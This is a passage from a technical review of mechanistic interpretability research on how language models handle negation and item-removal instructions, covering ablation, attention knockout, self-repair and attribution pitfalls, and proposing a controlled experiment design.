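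Training a model only to lower one answer or only to raise another can go wrong, as an experiment with Gemma 3 12B shows. Before training, the model changed its answer on 58.1% of the negated questions in one dataset. The first method below only penalised the original answer, and the second only rewarded an alternative. The third, which Yoon and colleagues designed, amplified the changes in logits that "not" already caused.

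| Training method | Answers changed | Changed answers of the right kind | Diversity of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 99.7% | 90.9% |
| Penalise the original answer | 99.95% | 54.0% | 75.2% |
| Reward an alternative | 96.8% | 100% | 8.0% |
| Amplify the existing change | 96.6% | 99.9% | 86.5% |

Diversity is the share of answers that differ from the most common one for that kind of question. The model that learned only to avoid "Madrid" often gave answers that were not cities, while the one that learned only to produce alternatives kept repeating the same few. These results show what training can do, and the mechanism in a model without this training may combine the two effects differently.

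### Where the two studies part

Both studies trace the effect of "not" through a neighbouring phrase to the last token, which it reaches in the middle layers. Both also find that later MLPs raise the logits of alternatives. They disagree about what happens to the excluded answer. Zhou and colleagues find that attention outputs directly lower its logit in some prompts, whereas Yoon and colleagues describe heads that mainly stop retrieving it.

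Some of this disagreement may come from the methods. Zhou's group examined what the layers write when the prompt contains "not", so a token at the bottom of their lists has been lowered relative to the rest of the vocabulary. Yoon's group relied more on differences between the ordinary and the negated question, in which a smaller positive contribution looks the same as a negative one. Their evidence for withheld support comes from the attention weights, which doesn't rule out direct suppression elsewhere in the model. Tests of forbidden words suggested a similar mixture of direct suppression and withheld support.

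The studies also explain failures differently. The first attributes them to late heads that push the wrong answer back up, and the second to a correction that is too weak or favours the wrong candidate. These explanations are compatible, because a correction is only too weak relative to whatever opposes it. But cutting off late attention improved accuracy considerably in the first study, while removing selected heads' access to the answer-related words hardly helped in the second. The first study used base models and fairly natural sentences, while the second used instruction-tuned models and odd questions, so it's hard to say which difference matters.

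A third study, *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026), doesn't resolve the disagreement. It measured the log-probability of a single word in affirmative and negated sentences, which can't separate promotion from suppression. In GPT-2 small, heads in layers 4 to 6 mattered most. Switching them off weakened the response to negation on the study's own sentences but slightly strengthened it on an outside dataset.

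### What carries over to removal

In the boxes task the right answer is already in the text, so a constructed representation of "not the jar" would be of little use. It would cover the other 99 items in the dataset and would not favour "clock", which is in Box 2, over "brain", which is in Box 4. The model would still need to identify what else is in Box 2, and the copying heads that do this already raise the logit of "clock". Promoting answers that a model favours, such as "key" for Gemma-2-2B, could even cause errors.

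The model could still promote alternatives by retrieving them. Sen Sharma and colleagues looked at a few prompts that asked for a listed item outside a given category, and found that the heads that normally pick out matching items attended to the items outside that category. They presented this only as an illustration and did not intervene on those prompts. If similar heads handle removals, they would attend to "clock" rather than "jar".

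In such a head, promoting an alternative and withholding support from the removed item may be the same event. The head's attention weights sum to one, so any weight it takes from the removed item, "jar", must go to other tokens. If that weight goes to the rival, "clock", the same change reduces support for "jar" and increases support for "clock". If it goes to the first token of the prompt, "jar" loses support but "clock" gains none. The two effects are easier to separate in negation, because the heads that stop retrieving "Madrid" needn't be the components that supply "Paris".

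The existing measurements don't show selective promotion of "clock". Tang and colleagues found that a removal instruction raised the logits of most other items, including those in other boxes. A rise shared by "clock" and "brain" can put both words ahead of "jar", but it doesn't help the model choose between them. Tang and colleagues plotted the items that remained in the queried box separately from all the others, so their data could show whether "clock" gains more than "brain".

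The models often omitted the remaining jar in the two-jar prompts, which counts against a purely promotional account. A mechanism that only raised the logits of the queried box's current contents would raise that jar's logit along with the clock's. The removal must therefore act on the name "jar" itself, either by lowering its logit or by excluding it from the support that other items receive. Deleting the remove tag brought the missing jar back in most of these cases, which also supports this conclusion.

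The early steps of negation resemble removal more closely than the late ones do. Zhou and colleagues could tell from the vector at the negated word whether "not" came before it, with almost perfect accuracy by layer 4. As with the remove tag, a trace of the earlier word in that vector would be enough to produce this result. In their account, middle-layer attention then carries the combined information to the last token. The unidentified component that uses the remove tag could do the same. But Attention Sink would be a risky way to look for it, because cutting the last token off from the text may also stop the model from finding the clock.

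## Interventions that separate a dedicated mechanism from general attention effects

Suppose a researcher ablates an attention head in CodeLlama-13B and the model starts to name the removed jar. The head may respond specifically to removals, or it may lower the logit of any word that occurs twice or that the model is about to copy. Researchers found heads with broad effects like these in both the names task and the forbidden-word tests. An effect on removal prompts alone therefore does not show that a model has a dedicated mechanism for removal.

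### Tests for a dedicated mechanism

The word "dedicated" is useful only if an experiment could show that a component isn't dedicated. A workable definition has four parts:

- The component responds to removal and not to mere mention. It lowers "jar" more after "Remove the jar from Box 2" than after a sentence that names the jar and leaves it in place.
- It acts on the removed item more than on matched items. "Jar" falls further than "clock", which started in the same box.
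- It follows the item. If the instruction removes the clock instead, the component acts on "clock".
- The model needs it. Without the component, much of the gap between "clock" and "jar" disappears.

The component can also do other things. For example, a remove tag might direct a general negative head to the word "jar". Even if other tasks use the same head, the route from the instruction through the tag to the logit could pass all four tests. By itself, L10H7 in GPT-2 small would presumably fail the first test, because it lowers the logits of words the model is about to copy whether or not anything has been removed.

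Matched items matter because an instruction can shift many logits at once. To check for this, the researchers in *How Language Models Process Negation* replaced the two answers to each question with arbitrary words and measured the effect of "not" again, repeating this 500 times. In every model, fewer than 0.2% of the repeats gave an effect as large as the one for the real answers. A removal study could make the same comparison using the other items in the prompt.

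At least four general effects could lower the logit for "jar" after a removal instruction. First, the instruction names the jar a second time, and a model may penalise repeated words. Second, it makes "jar" the most recently named item. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a head in Gemma-2-2B that counteracts recency. Ablating it reduced the correct value's lead over a competing value. Such a head could lower the logit for "jar" after any sentence that names it last. Third, any extra sentence takes attention from the rest of the prompt. Fourth, late layers often lower the logit of the model's most confident prediction, which may well be "jar" before the removal.

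### Blocking attention

If knocking out attention from the final "the" to the second "jar" raises the logit of "jar" relative to that of "clock", the suppression seems to depend on that link. General damping in the late layers doesn't easily explain this result, because those layers are still running.

Blocking an attention link before the softmax, as *Back to the Question* (2026) does, increases the remaining weights. If the blocked position had weight *b*, every other weight *a* becomes *a* / (1 − *b*).

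Suppose a copying head attends to "clock", "jar" and the first token of the prompt, and adds 6 to an item's logit for each unit of attention. A researcher blocks the head's attention to "clock". For comparison, the last row of the table shows the result of keeping the attention weights and setting the value vector at "clock" to zero. All the numbers are invented.

| | Weight on "clock" | Weight on "jar" | Weight on the first token | Added to "clock" | Added to "jar" |
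|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Attention to "clock" blocked | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Value at "clock" set to zero | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.2 |

The knockout doubles the head's support for "jar" even though nothing in this head suppresses "jar", so the result could be mistaken for evidence that attending to "clock" does. Blocking attention to the removal instruction could have the same effect, because the first "jar", in the description, gains weight and its logit rises. The problem is worst when the blocked position has a large weight; blocking one with a weight of 0.02 raises the other weights by only 2%.

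Rescaling can matter in practice too. In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared zeroing and masking in a model that controls a robot. Its attention layers place a lot of weight on a marker at the start of the input. Setting that marker's value to zero changed the layers' output by 2.96 on average, in the units of the model's activations. Masking the marker changed it by 5.67, so the extra attention to other positions pushed the output further from normal. Yet masking changed the robot's final actions less than zeroing did. The size of a change inside one layer therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect on the final actions.

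A researcher can check for rescaling by repeating the experiment with the value set to zero, or by blocking another position with a similar weight. Token Lens avoids rescaling because it only reads what a head writes from one word and changes no weights. Rescaling is a larger problem in Attention Sink, which blocks nearly every position.

### Changing the values, the weights or the route

Head ablation shows whether the model depends on a head in a given prompt, but by itself it rules out none of the four general effects. For example, ablating a head that penalises repetition would also raise the logit of "jar". The test helps separate a dedicated mechanism from these effects when ablating the same head hardly changes the logit of "jar" on a matched prompt without a removal.

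Patching the values while keeping the attention weights fixed rules out redistributed attention as the cause of any change. A researcher could take the value vector at the second "jar" from a prompt that only mentions the jar and insert it into the removal prompt. If the logit of "jar" recovers, the head was using information at that word that depends on the removal. Recency and repetition can't explain the difference, because the word's position and number of mentions are the same in both prompts. Dahiya and Blondin used a value swap to show that their copying heads follow a name's identity, although a swap in the names task can't test for removal.

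Zheng and colleagues also show why a value swap should be compared with the same swap at other positions. They replaced the values at two heavily attended positions with values from another scene, rescaled to the original length, and the robot's success rate fell by 3 to 7 percentage points. The same swap at two less prominent positions lowered it by 28 points, so large attention weights had not identified the positions that mattered most.

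The reverse experiment changes the attention weights and keeps the values. It tests for heads that steer attention, because the content of "jar" stays the same. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses an extreme version that makes each chosen head attend equally to every position up to the current one. This destroys all selective attention in those heads and would probably stop a boxes model from finding the clock. Copying the attention weights from a neutral-mention prompt would be less disruptive. If "jar" recovers, the removal had changed where the heads attend. The researcher would still need to check whether attention moved away from "jar" in particular or from all the items.

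Some late layers respond to any confident prediction, and their responses can obscure a head's own effect. Path patching excludes these responses by changing only what the head sends directly to the logits.

Erasing a direction, as in the deletion of the remove tag, doesn't change the words or their order, so it can show that recency alone doesn't cause the suppression. It can rule out repetition only if the erased direction doesn't also carry information about repetition, and a real concern with the existing removal experiments is that it might.

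### When later components compensate

Ablation can also make an important head look unimportant. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied what happens when later components make up for an ablated head. They defined

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the total change in the correct word's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

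The signs reverse for a suppressing head. Suppose a head directly lowers the logit of "jar" by 1.9, but ablating it raises that logit by only 0.6. Later components offset the other 1.3, so a researcher who looked only at the ablation would underestimate the head's direct effect by about two thirds.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text, mostly for heads in later layers. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

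Part of the effect comes from the rescaling step before the unembedding, which divides the final vector by a number *S* that grows with the vector's length. If ablation changes this number to *S′*, then with no other components responding,

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) logit + (S/S′) ΔDE.

A small change in *S* can matter because the first term multiplies the whole logit. With a logit of 14 and S/S′ equal to 1.02, the term adds 0.28. Rushing and Nanda measured this ratio for one head in Pythia 160M, on the words where the head contributed most. The ratio was above 1 in 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with one from unrelated text, 99% when they used an average, and 100% when they used zero. They roughly estimate that, across many layers and models, this rescaling offsets 30% of a head's direct effect.

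They suggest that the vector usually gets shorter because a head's output tends to point the same way as the rest of the residual stream. A head that suppresses "jar" may point against the rest of the stream. Ablating that head could then lengthen the vector and shrink all the logits, which would hide some of the recovery of "jar". This prediction about suppressing heads is an extrapolation, because their experiments focused on heads that raise the correct word.

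Self-repair can also occur because a later component normally cancels part of an earlier one's output. If a head adds *x* to a logit and a later MLP neuron responds by subtracting 0.7*x*, the net effect is 0.3*x*. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. Rushing and Nanda traced much of the MLPs' self-repair to a few such neurons at a time, but the neurons varied by prompt.

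McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers in GPT-2 small, then measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed. The negative heads L10H7 and L11H10, which perform copy suppression, accounted for 39% of the total compensation for the lost name movers, because they no longer had a strong prediction of "Mary" to lower. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which contribute little until the name movers are ablated.

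This could easily hide a removal mechanism. If ablating an inhibition head let the copying heads add 2.0 to the logit of "jar", a copy-suppressing head might respond to the stronger prediction by subtracting 0.8. The researcher would see a rise of only 1.2 and, worse, might mistake the copy-suppressing head for the removal mechanism when it had only responded to the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda recommend holding the final rescaling fixed, using path patching, or avoiding zero ablation. They also point out that self-repair interferes less with finding important heads than with measuring their effects, since it is usually incomplete and a few heads matter far more than the rest. This is less reassuring for removal, where the effect may come from many weak heads.

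### When a negative contribution is only a correction

Direct logit attribution doesn't disturb the model, so it can't trigger self-repair. But it can mislead for a related reason. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, examined a four-layer model in which later heads erase the output of an early one. They measured how much of a vector **b** is present in a vector **a** with the ratio

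PR = (a · b) / ‖b‖².

The output of an attention head in the first layer, L0H2, stayed in the residual stream until the third layer. Six of the eight heads in that layer together removed about 91% of it by writing output in the opposite direction. To check that these heads were responding to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the vectors that the later heads use to compute their values. This stopped most of the erasure, with 91% of L0H2's output surviving the layer, compared with 12% normally.

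Direct logit attribution counts the early head's output and its erasure as two separate contributions to the answer. In random text, the two were strongly negatively correlated, and the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution on average.

The researchers then wrote prompts that exposed the error. For "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the method credited L0H2 with favouring "bottom" over "top". But the credit stayed the same when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so the head can't have been using the prompt to choose the word. Other heads with high scores lost them under the same replacement, as heads that use the prompt should.

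A late head that contributes −1.5 to the "jar" logit may be erasing an early output that happened to add 1.5, so that their total effect is zero. Subtracting the early output from the late head's values would reveal this. So would a prompt without a removal, where a head that erases should contribute about the same negative amount. Janiak and colleagues found this kind of erasure in one small model, and it's unclear how common it is in larger ones. They recommend testing prompts with different correct answers and combining attribution with activation patching.

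### Late layers that lower confident answers

A fall in the last layers is particularly weak evidence of removal, because correct answers fall there too. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, asked models for facts such as the capital of France. In GPT-2 small, the answer's probability rose in the later layers and then dropped in the last one. They saw a similar drop in larger GPT-2 models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, both with and without worked examples in the prompt.

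The two known negative heads of GPT-2 small were obvious candidates for the suppression mechanism. Replacing their country-specific output with an average mainly reduced the suppression of the country's name, "France", and the last-layer drop for "Paris" remained.

Lv and colleagues traced the suppression of the answer to two broader effects. Most heads in the last layer attended to the first token and wrote vectors that favour common tokens such as "and" or the full stop, which diluted the answer. The final MLP then moved the residual stream towards an average of all tokens, weighted by how often they occur. When they restricted the heads' attention to the current position and subtracted the constant part of the MLP's output, the answer's average probability rose from 5.5% to 25.9%.

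They interpret this as protection against confident mistakes, though they tested the link to word frequency only in GPT-2 models. Neither removals nor bans trigger it. In a boxes prompt, it would presumably act on "clock" at least as much as on "jar", because "clock" is the leading candidate. A study of removal should therefore measure how the last layer changes the gap between the two, and compare that with the change in a prompt without a removal.

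The choice of measure also affects whether a study detects the drop. Lv and colleagues note that an earlier study missed it by tracking the answer's rank, since "Paris" can stay in first place while losing most of its probability.

### Strengthening heads that favour the truth

Heads can also seem more selective than they are when researchers test them only where suppression helps. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined such a case in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, using prompts that state something false and then repeat the sentence without its ending, as in "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The model can copy "Indonesian" or recall "English".

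Ortu et al. had found that a few heads favour the true answer and suggested that they suppress copies of the false one. In GPT-2 small, these are again L10H7 and L11H10. Campregher and colleagues multiplied the attention weight that the heads place on the false answer by a factor α and left the value vectors unchanged. They used 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 small:

| Factor α | True answers from GPT-2 small |
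|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% |
| 1 (normal) | 4.1% |
| 2 | 13.8% |
| 5 | 50.3% |
| 10 | 52.7% |
| 100 | 0.7% |

Up to a point, strengthening the heads makes the model more truthful. Strengthening random heads in the same layers by factors of up to 10 had little effect, so the improvement depends on these particular heads.

The crucial test made the first sentence true, so that copying from it gave the right answer. A head that suppresses only false answers should not affect this case, but true answers became steadily less common as α grew. GPT-2 small gave them less than 90% of the time at α = 5 and less than 70% at α = 10. Pythia 6.9B, with its own set of heads, also fell below 70% at α = 10 and mostly answered "the" or "also" when it failed. Strengthening these heads therefore makes the models less likely to output copied tokens, whether right or wrong.

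The test is limited because a factor of 10 makes a head write far more than it ever would in normal use. The random-head comparison covered only prompts with false statements, so some of the decline on prompts with true statements could come from the size of the change. The researchers also set the attention weights themselves, so the experiment shows only what the heads write once they attend to a word. In an unmodified model, the heads might still attend more to false answers than to true ones.

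Suppressing a copy helps only if the model has another source for the answer. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the true answer was part of the subject's name. At α = 10, the model gave the true answer in 71% of those prompts but only 23% of the others, where it often produced an unrelated word.

Averages over many kinds of question can also hide selective heads. One head in Pythia 6.9B had almost no average effect on the competition between the two answers, but it favoured the true answer in some categories and the false one in others. A removal study that averages over all 100 item names could miss a head like this.

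### Repetition as an alternative to the global tag

The same doubt applies to removal. In the prompts Tang and colleagues used to measure suppression, "jar" occurs twice and "clock" once, and in their two-jar prompts "jar" occurs three times. A mechanism that lowers the logits of repeated names, regardless of the verb, would make a model drop the jar from every box, just as a global remove tag would.

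Deleting the tag brings "jar" back with every mention still in place, but this may not answer the objection, because the probe may have learned to detect repetition. In its training data, the initial description and PUT instructions always named items that were new to the text, while a removal always named one that had occurred before. Apart from moves, removed items were therefore the same as repeated ones, so a probe that detected only repetition would be right almost every time. Deleting its directions might erase the model's record that "jar" is a repeated word.

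The names task makes this a serious possibility. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced what the fully trained Pythia 160M model had stored at the second "John", its strong preference for "Mary" became a slight preference for "John". This resembles the jar's return, even though the names task involves no removal.

Repetition alone can't determine the answer. Llama-3.1-70B named returned items 99% of the time, although they had been mentioned three times, and models can also name a moved item, which has been mentioned twice. But a strong signal from "Put the jar into Box 2" could outweigh a penalty for repetition just as it could outweigh a remove tag. Items removed from the queried box also fall further in rank than items removed elsewhere with the same number of mentions, but they probably start from a higher score.

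It is uncertain whether repeating a word raises or lowers its logit. Contextual entrainment would raise the logit of "jar" after a second mention, but in the names task, the net effect of repeating a name is to lower its logit.

### A control that names the item without removing it

No published study appears to have run the boxes task with a neutral second mention of the item as a control. The design proposed in the table includes this control. The first three prompts begin with "The jar and the clock are in Box 2, the brain is in Box 4." The last begins with "The jar is in Box 2, the clock and the jar are in Box 4."

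| Prompt | Instructions and question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention | Inspect the jar in Box 2. Box 2 contains the | jar or clock |
| Jar removed | Remove the jar from Box 2. Inspect the clock in Box 2. Box 2 contains the | clock |
| Clock removed | Inspect the jar in Box 2. Remove the clock from Box 2. Box 2 contains the | jar |
| Two jars, neutral mention | Inspect the jar in Box 2. Box 4 contains | the clock and the jar |

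Testing the two-jar prompt requires no access to the model's internals. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", CodeLlama-13B left out the other jar in 56% of cases. If it does so about as often after "Inspect the jar in Box 2", the global effect comes from repetition. If the failures mostly disappear, the effect depends on the verb.

The jar-removed and clock-removed prompts allow a more exact measurement. Both name each item twice, in the same positions and with the same two verbs. Let *g* be the logit of "clock" minus the logit of "jar". The effect of removing an item, compared with inspecting it, is

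r = ( g(jar removed) − g(clock removed) ) / 2.

Any fixed preference for one item, including one due to recency, cancels out, so repetition, recency and general damping alone should give an *r* near zero. Comparing the logits of "jar" and "clock" with that of "brain" would show whether a positive *r* comes from "jar" falling or "clock" rising. Running the instructions in the opposite order as well would guard against interactions between verb and position.

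Both items start in Box 2, so the pair also avoids the impossible removals that hampered Tang and colleagues' search for a removal circuit.

The researcher could then start patching at the item names in the instructions. They would swap the vectors at "jar" and "clock" between the two prompts, one layer at a time, and look for the layers where the model's preference reverses. At those words, the prompts differ only in the verbs that came before. The researcher could also train a new probe to distinguish inspected items from removed ones. Both are second mentions, so the probe couldn't rely on repetition, and deleting its directions would be a fairer test of the remove tag.

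The next step is to trace the effect from the item name to heads at the final "the". Patching only the values that a head reads at "jar", with its attention weights fixed, would find heads that write something different because of the removal. Patching only the keys, with the values fixed, would find heads whose attention the tag changes directly. Path patching can also test whether an inhibition head carries the tag to the final position and alters the copying heads' queries. The 45 copying heads that Tang and colleagues identified for the initial description are natural receivers to examine.

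Ablating the candidate heads would show whether suppression depends on them. The researcher should choose them on one set of item names and test them on another, replace their outputs with averages from the balanced prompts, and compare the effect with that of ablating random heads from the same layers. The researcher would also need to ablate candidates in groups, because many heads may each contribute a little, and to hold later components fixed in some runs, because they may compensate for the ablation. Inserting the candidates' outputs from a removal prompt into a neutral-mention prompt would test whether they are sufficient to suppress "jar".

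The experiment should use more than one verb of each kind, because "Inspect" may have effects of its own, and a component that responds to "Remove" may respond to the word more than to its meaning. Other neutral sentences could include "Look at the jar in Box 2", and other removals could include "Take the jar out of Box 2". The experiment could also include "Remove the label from the jar in Box 2", which contains the verb but leaves the jar where it is. A component that also lowers the logit for "jar" after this sentence is probably responding to the nearby verb.
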